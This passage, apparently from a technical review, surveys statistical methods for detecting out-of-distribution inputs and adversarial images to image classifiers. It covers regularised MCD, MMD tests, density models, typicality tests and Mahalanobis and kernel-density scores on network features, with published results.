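The problem is worse for ImageNet. At the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 values, and no class has more than 1,300 training images. The covariance matrix of every subset of a class therefore has a determinant of zero, so MCD cannot rank the subsets by determinant. Pooling all 1.28 million training images would avoid this, but the covariance matrix would have 11 billion distinct entries.

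### Regularised MCD and its price

Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, make the method work in any number of dimensions by mixing each subset's covariance matrix with a fixed target matrix. They first standardise every variable with robust estimates of its centre and spread. For each subset $H$ they then calculate

$$K(H) = \rho\, T + (1-\rho)\, c\, S(H)$$

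where $S(H)$ is the subset's covariance matrix, $c$ is the usual consistency factor and $T$ is the target. The simplest target is the identity matrix, which treats the variables as uncorrelated. The method selects the subset for which $K(H)$ has the smallest determinant. Because $T$ has some spread in every direction, the determinant is never zero when $\rho$ is positive, and Boudt and colleagues prove that a modified C-step still never increases it.

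The method chooses the weight $\rho$ from the data. With the identity as target, it uses the smallest $\rho$ that keeps the largest variance in any direction within 50 times the smallest. If the subset's covariance matrix already meets this limit, $\rho$ is zero and the result is ordinary MCD.

In simulations with 200 observations of 400 variables, the method resisted outliers well. The table compares the mean squared error of its covariance estimates, using a subset of half the data, with that of a standard regularised estimate that has no protection against outliers.

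| Share of outliers | Regularised MCD | Standard regularised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0083 | 0.0007 |
| 20% | 0.0097 | 2.98 |
| 40% | 0.0106 | 14.7 |

On clean data, the robust estimate had about 12 times the error of the standard one. On a real dataset of 39 gasoline samples, each measured at 226 wavelengths, the method identified all six samples that contained added ethanol.

Rescaling individual variables doesn't affect regularised MCD distances, but replacing the variables with linear combinations of them does. For example, converting pixels from red, green and blue to brightness and two colour differences would change the regularised distances but not the ordinary MCD ones. Boudt and colleagues also found that, with regularisation, the chi-square cut-off no longer fits well when there are many variables relative to the number of observations.

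Raw images would probably need much more regularisation than these examples, because the pixels of a photograph tend to get brighter or darker together. In the simulations, $\rho$ averaged at most 0.18 on clean data. If overall brightness accounted for a quarter of the variance of 3,072 standardised pixels, the variance in that direction would be 768. With almost no variance in some other direction, the rule would set $\rho$ to about $768/(768+49) = 0.94$. The estimate would then consist mostly of the target, and the detector would use little of the information in the training images about correlations between pixels. A target with equal correlations between all pixels could account for overall brightness, but not for patterns such as a bright sky above dark ground.

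### MMD when the difference stays the same

The error of an MMD estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the dimension, but if the true MMD shrinks as dimensions are added, the same error can hide it. MMD has a better reputation in high dimensions because of this error rate. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that the reputation comes from confusing estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero.

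Whether power falls also depends on how the difference between the distributions changes with dimension. Consider two Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction, one centred on the origin. The other could be centred at (1, 0, ..., 0), so that only one coordinate shifts, or at (1, 1, ..., 1), so that they all do. In the second case each new dimension adds evidence, and the distributions become easier to tell apart. Gretton and colleagues used the second case in their 2012 article and found that power declined only slowly.

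Reddi and colleagues propose a fairer comparison that keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant. This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions, and it measures how much evidence one observation provides to someone who knows both. A shift of 1 in a single coordinate gives a divergence of 0.5 in any number of dimensions.

On such distributions, the test's power fell with dimension at every bandwidth tried, from 1 to $d$. The median rule gave the highest power. In a similar experiment with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, bandwidths wider than the median rule's did better, but power still fell. Power also fell when the two distributions were Gaussians with the same mean that differed only in the variance of one coordinate.

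The reason is visible in the formula for the true MMD. For the shifted Gaussians and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sigma$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}\right)^{d/2}\left(1-e^{-1/(2\sigma^2+4)}\right)$$

A small bandwidth makes the first bracket shrink exponentially. With $\sigma = 1$ and 3,072 dimensions, the squared MMD is below $10^{-700}$. Setting $\sigma$ to about $\sqrt{d}$, as the median rule does, prevents this, but the second bracket still shrinks as $1/d$. The table gives the squared MMD for $\sigma = \sqrt{d}$ and the standard deviation of the estimate from chance alone when each sample has 100 observations.

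| Dimensions | Squared MMD | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00033 |
| 3,072 | 0.00012 | 0.00019 |

The test would almost always detect the shift in ten dimensions and usually miss it in 3,072. Chance variation also shrinks with dimension, though more slowly, so the required sample size grows only as $\sqrt{d}$. With 1,000 observations per sample, the test would detect the shift in 3,072 dimensions. High dimension therefore affects MMD far less than KDE, whose data requirement grows exponentially.

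On raw images, how easily MMD detects a change depends largely on how many pixels the change affects. A camera that makes every pixel slightly brighter resembles the shift to (1, 1, ..., 1), which MMD detects easily, even if the classifier can cope with it. A small new object in the picture is closer to the shift in one coordinate. The tumour samples that Gretton and colleagues distinguished with only 25 tissues may also have been easy to tell apart, if the disease changed the activity of many genes at once.

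These calculations use simple distributions, and Reddi and colleagues say their work does not settle the question. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still describes the behaviour of such tests in high dimensions as largely unexplored.

### The average image

The remaining problems would persist even if we knew the training distribution exactly. Suppose it is a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a random sample is 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of 78. The mean image has a distance of zero, so a detector that flags large distances can never flag it, though it resembles no real sample. The probability that a sample's Mahalanobis distance is at most half the typical value is below $10^{-400}$.

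The density is highest at the centre, but the region around the centre has very little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, and the higher density near the centre does not offset this. Nearly all samples therefore fall in a thin shell about 55.4 standard deviations from the centre. The average of thousands of photographs is a blurred, nearly uniform grey, so a camera with a fogged lens could produce images close to this average.

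KDE can have the same weakness. For any distribution with finite variance, the expected squared distance from a random point to the mean is half the expected squared distance between two random points. If distances are concentrated, the average image is closer to practically every training image than real images are to each other, so KDE assigns it a higher density than real images. In the Gaussian example, the average image's squared distance to a training image is about 3,072, while a new sample's squared distance to even the nearest of 50,000 training images is about 5,600. The average image therefore gets a higher density than the new sample at any bandwidth.

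Without concentration, this need not happen. In the earlier example of two clusters centred on −5 and 5, the expected squared distance from a point to the mean is 26, and between two points it is 52. But each point has half of the others close by, so KDE with a suitable bandwidth correctly gives the empty middle a low density.

Photographs probably fall between the two examples, because their pixels are strongly correlated. If the data effectively varied in only 30 independent directions, the squared distance from a new sample to the nearest of 50,000 training points would be about 20, compared with about 30 from the average image to a typical training point. A narrow bandwidth could then give the new sample a higher estimated density than the average image, while a wide one would still give the average image the higher density.

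MMD has the same weakness when it scores a single input, because it then ranks inputs in the same order as KDE. But it can detect a batch by its lack of variety, for example when a broken camera sends 100 copies of the average image. In the Gaussian example, with a bandwidth of $\sqrt{d}$, the squared MMD for such a batch is about 0.15, hundreds of times the chance variation.

### House numbers that score above the training images

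Better density estimates don't solve the problem either. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) tested neural networks that learn a density over images. One of them, Glow, converts an image into an equally long list of numbers through a series of reversible steps. The numbers should follow a simple Gaussian distribution, and Glow calculates the image's density from their density and from how much each step stretches or compresses space.

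They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by 3,072. Lower values mean higher density.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| Constant colour | 0.589 |

The Glow network gave SVHN's photographs of house numbers a much higher density than the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles it was trained on. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension amounts to a factor of about $2^{3300}$ per image. A detector that flagged low densities would have been worse than guessing. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also gave SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained Glow networks made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout. A Glow network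 trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the reversal to simple pixel statistics. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less. As in the earlier example with the narrower bell curve, inputs that vary less around the same mean have a higher average log density. To second order, the difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log p \,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\big)$$

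where $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log density at the shared mean, and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Both factors are negative in the relevant sense, so the result is positive. The derivation is only approximate and covers a restricted version of Glow in which the steps stretch space equally for every image. That version showed the same reversal in their experiments.

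The same thing would happen with a Mahalanobis score. Nalisnick and colleagues report pixel variances that, averaged over the three colours, are about 18% lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. If the pixels were independent and Gaussian, an SVHN image would have a squared distance of about 2,530 from the centre of CIFAR-10. That is nearly seven standard deviations below the 3,072 expected for CIFAR-10 images, so almost every SVHN image would look more typical than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues also moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the density of both datasets.

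### Testing for typicality

If OOD images can have an unusually high density, a detector should flag densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test. For a batch of $M$ inputs and a density model $p$, it calculates

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

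where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. The test raises an alarm if this difference exceeds a threshold, which comes from repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out images. In the Gaussian example, a batch of one would be enough to expose the average image, because its log density is about 39 standard deviations too high.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten. It did much worse when the new images had densities similar to those of the training data. Even with 150 images per batch, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two have different classes. A more likely reason is that both were drawn from the same pool of web images. With Glow trained on celebrity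 face photographs, the densities of both CIFAR datasets overlapped so closely with those of the faces that the test could not separate either dataset from the faces.

The test's weakness is that it reduces each image to one number. In the Gaussian example, an absurd image with one pixel 55.4 standard deviations from its mean and every other pixel exactly average has a squared distance of 3,072, so the test would accept it.

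MMD can use more of the image than the typicality test can. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the two tests using a PixelCNN trained on small pictures of clothing. The new images were letters in various typefaces, whose densities matched those of the clothing almost perfectly. The typicality test flagged 1% of the batches of ten letters, and MMD flagged all of them. With handwritten digits, the typicality test flagged 100% and MMD flagged 27%. The MMD test used a kernel derived from the density model, so the comparison did not test a Gaussian kernel on pixels. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments, Nalisnick and colleagues found MMD too slow to make decisions in a running system.

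Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues show in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) that the typicality test is a form of MMD with the kernel $k(x,y) = \log p(x)\log p(y)$. This kernel is not characteristic, because it compares only average log densities. They therefore combine the typicality test with a score test, which measures how strongly the new inputs would push the model's parameters away from their trained values.

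For a Gaussian model with a known covariance, the score test detects changes in the mean. If every pixel in a batch of 100 images shifts by 0.03 standard deviations, the typicality statistic moves by only about a third of its standard deviation, while the score statistic moves by 3.5 standard deviations. The typicality test flags a single image equal to the model's mean, but the score test does not. Bergamin and colleagues convert both results to p-values and combine them because, they argue, no single statistic is best against every kind of OOD input.

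### Density depends on the coordinates

Typicality still relies on density, and density depends on how one represents the data. Järve and colleagues' waiting times have already shown that a change of scale can reverse which of two values has the higher density. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* develops this into a general objection. If a reversible function $f$ converts images into another format, no information is lost, so a perfect classifier would give each image the same label in both formats. The paper argues that, with unlimited data, an OOD detector should also give the same answer in both. But the density changes according to

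$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert}$$

where the determinant of $J_f(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$, measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Stretching a region lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density.

Under the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the average image has the highest density when images are described by their pixel values. Describing each image instead by its distance $r$ from the centre and a set of angles multiplies the density by $r^{3071}$ and a factor that depends on the angles. Since $r$ is zero at the centre, the average image now has the lowest density, even though the distribution of images has not changed.

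Other changes of coordinates remove all differences in density. In one dimension, we can replace each value with the probability of drawing a lower one. For a standard bell curve, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a density of 1 throughout, so a density threshold can no longer distinguish 0 from 3. The typicality test fails too, because every input has the average log density. The same construction works in many dimensions, one coordinate at a time. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* also shows that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples with two-dimensional Gaussian data in which density-based detection can fail after such a change.

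The argument shows that density scores succeed on pixels only when the pixel format suits the task, not that they must fail. Nobody might choose coordinates as strange as these in practice, but the usual format is also partly a matter of convention. Standard image files store a nonlinear function of light intensity, so converting them to actual intensities would change the ranking of images by density. MCD distances stay the same under reversible linear changes of coordinates, but this conversion is nonlinear and would change them.

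The objection applies less strongly to MMD. Two distributions that differ in one set of coordinates also differ in every other set, so their MMD with a characteristic kernel is never zero. A change of coordinates can still make the difference much harder to detect with a given kernel and sample size.

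## First trials on image classifiers under attack, 2017

In 2017 one research group applied MMD to batches of raw inputs to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier chooses the wrong label. Another group looked for them by applying KDE to a network's features, one image at a time.

### MMD on raw inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution than the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This reasoning is hasty, since classifiers also mislabel ordinary inputs (their MNIST network got 0.8% of the test digits wrong). Even if the conclusion is right, it means only that the difference can be detected in a large enough batch of inputs, and their experiments measured how large that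 batch has to be.

The experiments used MNIST and two non-image datasets. One described Android apps, some of them malware, by 955 yes-or-no properties. The other had five measurements per blood sample, from patients with and without breast cancer. Each test compared a random batch of altered inputs with a batch of ordinary ones, using a Gaussian kernel directly on the input values and 10,000 resamplings to set the threshold. The false alarm rate on ordinary data was about 5%. Each test was repeated 200 times, and an attack counted as detected only if all 200 runs raised an alarm. The table gives the smallest batch size that achieved this.

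| Attack | Digits | Android apps | Blood samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many values changed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A few values changed | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Aimed at a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Aimed at a decision tree | over 500 | 50 | 50 |

About 50 adversarial inputs were usually enough for detection. Some of the Android results mean little, because attacks that change many values or target a linear classifier produce fractional values for features that can only be 0 or 1, which a much simpler check would find.

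On the digits, the result depended mostly on how much of the image the attack changed. The attack in the first row changed many pixels, each by up to 0.275 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attack in the second row changed about 20 pixels, and the one aimed at decision trees changed one pixel on average. A decision tree checks one pixel at a time, so changing a single pixel can be enough to change its answer. In batches of 1,000, ordinary test digits had an MMD of 0.105 from the training digits. The digits altered to fool the decision tree had an MMD of 0.100, so by this measure they were no more unusual than ordinary test digits. The MMD was 0.14 for the 20-pixel attack and 0.60 for the many-pixel attack.

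Grosse and colleagues also tried comparing altered inputs with the training data of a single class. According to their table, this cut the number of digits needed to detect the few-pixel attack from 100 to 50, but only when they used the digits' original class, which a defender doesn't know. They write that the predicted class works better, which contradicts the table.

Grosse and colleagues say the main limitation of such tests is that they cannot judge a single input. Adding ordinary inputs to a batch also weakened the test, as expected, since squared MMD falls with the square of the adversarial share. They tried the kernel test with a batch of one, along with other simple outlier detectors, and found that many of these methods could not cope with high-dimensional data. MMD for a single input ranks inputs in the same order as KDE, so this was in effect an early poor result for KDE on raw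 inputs. To find individual adversarial inputs, they instead retrained the classifier with an extra class for them.

### One density per class

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) scored images one at a time, using network features instead of pixels. They assumed that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface and that an adversarial change pushes an image off it without altering what the image shows. This surface may be strongly curved in pixel space, but earlier research suggested that the deeper layers of a network straighten it. Feinman and colleagues therefore estimated the density in the last hidden layer, which also has a more manageable number of dimensions.

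They used a separate KDE for each class and evaluated the one for the class that the network predicts:

$$\hat K(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features of image $x$, $t$ is the predicted class, and $X_t$ contains the training images of that class. The exponent lacks the usual factor of 2, so $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the bandwidth defined earlier.

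When a network misclassifies an altered 3 as an 8, the image's features have moved away from those of the 3s but may not have reached those of the 8s, in which case the estimated density for class 8 is low. Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST digits as the alteration grew. The density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the network's prediction changed.

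"Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts" (Feinman et al., 2017) distinguishes three positions that an adversarial image can have. If the image lies far from the training images of the predicted class, its density is low and KDE should detect it. If it lies close to them and also close to the boundary with another class, its density may look normal, but a small change to the image could change the network's prediction. Images are hardest to detect when they lie close to the predicted class and far from any boundary, in a pocket that no natural image occupies.

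For images near a boundary they added a second signal, based on dropout. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Feinman and colleagues kept it on after training, ran each image through the network $T = 50$ times, and measured how much the class probabilities $\hat y_i$ varied between runs:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_i \rVert^2 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat y_i \right\rVert^2$$

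With two classes, $U$ is 0 if every run gives the probabilities (1, 0). It is 0.5 if half of the runs give (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1).

### What the density contributed

Feinman and colleagues combined the two signals using logistic regression, with weights learned from adversarial examples. Across five kinds of attack, the combination had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. They plotted the results for density alone without giving figures, and those curves lay below the ones for the combination.

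Ma, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) and reported each signal separately. The table shows their AUROC figures averaged over five attacks.

| Dataset | Density alone | Dropout alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.8% | 61.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| SVHN | 84.2% | 87.2% | 90.8% |

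Averaging Feinman and colleagues' own results in the same way gives combined figures that agree to within 0.3 percentage points, so the breakdown probably applies to the original experiment too. On MNIST, most of the detection performance came from the density estimate. On CIFAR-10, dropout alone did better than the density estimate alone, and combining the two improved dropout's AUROC by only one point. The best-known figure, 92.6%, therefore comes from the dataset that suited KDE best.

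The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the score for density alone ranged from 64.9%, not far above guessing, to 98.7%. It was highest on images that the attack had pushed far beyond the boundary between classes. Feinman and colleagues found that dropout uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of these images, while the density fell for 98.8% of them. The network gave the same wrong answer on nearly every run, but the images' features apparently lay beyond those of the wrong class's training images.

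The density detector also worked on an attack it wasn't trained on, unlike the dropout detector. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on one simple attack and tested them on these overshooting images. The dropout detector had learned to flag high uncertainty, and its AUROC was 2.7%, far worse than guessing. The density detector reached 89.7%.

The density results are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues chose the bandwidth that detected adversarial examples best. It was 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, so a value that suits one network may be useless for another. They also object that density measures how much training data is nearby but not how it is arranged. In their two-dimensional example, an ordinary point and an adversarial one have the same density, but the ordinary point's neighbours lie roughly along a curve while the adversarial point's neighbours surround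 it. Their own method estimates the number of dimensions around an image from the distances to its nearest neighbours, and it beat the combined detector on every attack and dataset they tried.

### Digits are easier than photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that, on CIFAR-10, the MMD test did not distinguish altered images from originals even with 10,000 images, and that the kernel density estimate was higher for the altered image than for the original 80% of the time. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) later confirmed the MMD failure in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* and attributed it to the kernel, its bandwidth and dependence among the altered images.

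The density result conflicts with Feinman and colleagues' finding that the density fell for 70% to 99% of altered CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack. The two groups used different networks and altered the images differently. KDE's success on photographs seems to depend heavily on these choices, which is a serious weakness in a detector meant to work against unknown attacks.

Altered images are easier to detect on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, partly because it takes a larger change to fool a network on MNIST. Feinman and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between original and altered images for an attack that stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. The distance averaged 2.62 on MNIST and 0.48 on CIFAR-10, although a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values. Per value, the typical change was about 9% of the pixel range on MNIST and 0.9% on CIFAR-10. Most of an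 MNIST image is also plain black, so faint grey marks in the background are unlike anything in the training data, while similar marks in a photograph can pass for texture or camera noise.

These distances limit what MMD can detect in pixel space. If an attack moves images by an average distance $\delta$, then with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$

$$\text{MMD}(\text{original}, \text{altered}) \le \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

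because moving a point by $\delta$ moves its bump by at most $\delta/\sigma$ in the kernel's space. Two random images lie roughly 10 apart on MNIST and 20 apart on CIFAR-10. With these values as bandwidths, the squared MMD is at most 0.07 on MNIST and 0.0006 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the chance variation in the ten-dimensional Gaussian example was 0.003 with 100 observations per sample. If it is similar for images, a batch of 100 could reveal the change on MNIST but hardly on CIFAR-10.

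The limit alone does not explain a failure with 10,000 images, since chance variation would be about 100 times smaller with that many. The true MMD was probably far below the limit. An attack changes each image differently, and changes in different directions partly cancel out when MMD averages over the batch.

Carlini and Wagner advised researchers not to rely on MNIST alone. Their advice also applies to OOD detection, since MNIST's simple, centred digits and empty backgrounds can make a method look strong.

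### Adversarial examples as a stand-in for OOD inputs

Adversarial examples are convenient for testing OOD detectors, but they differ from most OOD inputs in ways that can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Grosse and colleagues' measurements on MNIST illustrate how it can look worse. They also measured the MMD between the training digits and digits they had mirrored, blurred or reduced in resolution:

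| Digits | MMD from the training digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test digits | 0.11 |
| Mirrored | 0.31 |
| Strongest attack in the comparison | 0.60 |
| Blurred | 1.02 |
| Reduced resolution | 2.16 |

Blurring the images, as a badly focused camera would, changed MMD more than any of the attacks did. An MMD test that misses adversarial examples may therefore still detect a faulty camera.

Success against adversarial examples also doesn't show that a density detector will catch pictures of unknown objects. An attack has to push an image across a class boundary, and the detector relies on traces of that shift in the image's features. A picture of an unknown object has not been shifted this way, and its features can fall among those of a training class, as the dogs' features fell among the cats' in the earlier example. Researchers tested feature densities on natural OOD images only later.

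The detectors of 2017 and 2018 also depended on adversarial examples, which can be generated in unlimited numbers. Feinman and colleagues used them to learn the weights of their two signals, and Ma and colleagues used them to tune the bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable supply of the OOD inputs that a deployed classifier will receive.

An alarm that counts as an error in adversarial detection can be correct in out-of-distribution detection. Feinman and colleagues added random noise to some ordinary images, changing them as much as the attacks had, and counted any alarm on these as false. This is sensible for adversarial detection, because the network still labelled most noisy images correctly. But someone monitoring a camera for faults would want an alarm on those images. Results on one task therefore need checking on the other, yet Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework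 for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, noted that most earlier work had tested detectors on only one of the two.

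## Density and distance scores on a classifier's features, 2018 to 2026

Feinman and colleagues estimated a kernel density in a classifier's last hidden layer. Lee and colleagues later measured Mahalanobis distances in that layer and earlier ones, and tested the same detector on out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples. Researchers were still refining the Mahalanobis score in 2026.

### What features keep and what they lose

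A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so the 50,000 training images provide about 98 images per dimension instead of 16. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so during training the network can separate two classes only by moving their features to opposite sides of a flat boundary. This tends to produce one fairly compact cluster per class. The features therefore suit a Mahalanobis distance or a kernel density much better than pixels do.

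The same training can discard information that a detector needs. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the class scores. With 512 features and ten classes, nine weighted sums of the features determine all the gaps, so moving an image's features in any of the other 503 directions leaves its class probabilities unchanged. An unfamiliar object may still produce unusual values in those directions, but training doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks classified these three with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance on its features distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

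### The distance to the nearest class

Lee and colleagues assume that the features $\phi(x)$ of each class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The log density of class $c$ is then, apart from a constant,

$$\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x)$$

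The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax compares the classes. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a network's class scores. Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to expect Gaussian features, but it is a weak reason, because features with other distributions can lead to the same form. The cancelled term depends on how far the features lie from the origin in every direction, including those that don't help to tell the classes apart. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, while softmax drops it.

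The score is the smallest squared distance to any class:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

As with pixels, one can estimate $\Sigma$ by pooling all the classes after subtracting each class's mean. Pooling is necessary on CIFAR-100, because 500 training images per class are too few to estimate separate covariance matrices of 512 features.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class, then measures the distance again. They found that this can further separate in-distribution and OOD images. The second adds up the distances from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression. An early layer produces many channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs in the image. They averaged each map to a single number.

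The table shows what each refinement contributed for a 34-layer ResNet that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The miss rate is FPR95 as Liang and colleagues define it, the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts.

| Score | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| Liang and colleagues' softmax-based detector | 13.5% | 96.7% |
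| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With pixel changes | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

On its own, the Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax probability but did much worse than Liang and colleagues' detector. It overtook that detector only with the refinements, both of which have settings that need tuning. For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues chose these settings, $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights, using 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 OOD images.

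Since a deployed system would rarely have such OOD images, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial examples instead. The ResNet's miss rate on SVHN rose from 3.6% to 24.2% when the training set was CIFAR-10, and from 8.1% to 58.1% when it was CIFAR-100. The method still beat the softmax probability, which missed 79.7% in the CIFAR-100 case. The increase was much smaller on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, where the CIFAR-10 network's miss rate rose from 1.1% to 1.9%.

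They also compared their Mahalanobis detector, on adversarial examples, with one that combined Feinman and colleagues' kernel density with the softmax probability. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC ranged from 92% to 99.9% over four attacks, and the kernel detector's ranged from 56% to 82%. But the Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of using several layers and altering the input pixels, so the comparison does not show that a Gaussian describes features better than KDE does.

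### One kernel density per channel

Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, brought KDE back to the features by avoiding high dimensions altogether. Like Lee and colleagues, they average each channel to a single number. They then estimate a separate one-dimensional density for every channel $c$ in every layer $l$:

$$\hat p_{lc}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{(\phi_{lc}(x)-\phi_{lc}(x_i))^2}{\sigma_{lc}^2}\right)$$

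Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are 5,000 random training images. The method does not use class labels, so each density covers all the classes.

Each channel has its own bandwidth $\sigma_{lc}$, set from the distances between training values and their $k$-th nearest neighbours. To choose $k$, Erdil and colleagues try seven values from 1 to 50 and keep the one for which the density of ordinary images most exceeds that of their adversarial versions. A logistic regression then learns a weighted sum of all the channel densities to distinguish training images from adversarial ones. The densities do not capture how channels vary together, and a weighted sum of them cannot detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values, although Erdil and colleagues say that the regression takes the relationships between channels into account.

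The paper compares KDE with Lee and colleagues' detector on the same ResNets, with both methods tuned on adversarial examples. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, KDE had a higher AUROC on three of the four image collections (98.4% to 99.1%, against 94.0% to 95.0%) and a lower one on the fourth, SVHN (95.4% against 97.0%). When they were trained on CIFAR-10, KDE's AUROC was higher on all four, by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

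A further experiment separates the effect of KDE from that of treating each channel alone. The table gives Erdil and colleagues' FPR95 for CIFAR-100, averaged over the four collections.

| | All channels of a layer together | Each channel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| KDE | 30.0% | 8.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from working in one dimension. KDE did worse than the Gaussian on whole layers, as expected from the theory of high-dimensional density estimation, and slightly better on single channels. On CIFAR-10, however, KDE did better on whole layers than on single channels (3.5% against 6.5%), so the number of dimensions cannot fully explain the results.

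These percentages can't be compared with Lee and colleagues' miss rates, probably because the two groups calculated FPR95 differently. For the softmax probability on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both report an AUROC of 89.9%, but Erdil and colleagues give an FPR95 of 25.8%, while it works out to 67.5% from Lee and colleagues' figures.

The method is also sensitive to the adversarial examples used to train its regression. Erdil and colleagues tried five attack strengths. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 8.7% at the strength they selected and between 13% and 46% at the others. The Mahalanobis detector's average varied less, between 24% and 30%, but its best result was worse.

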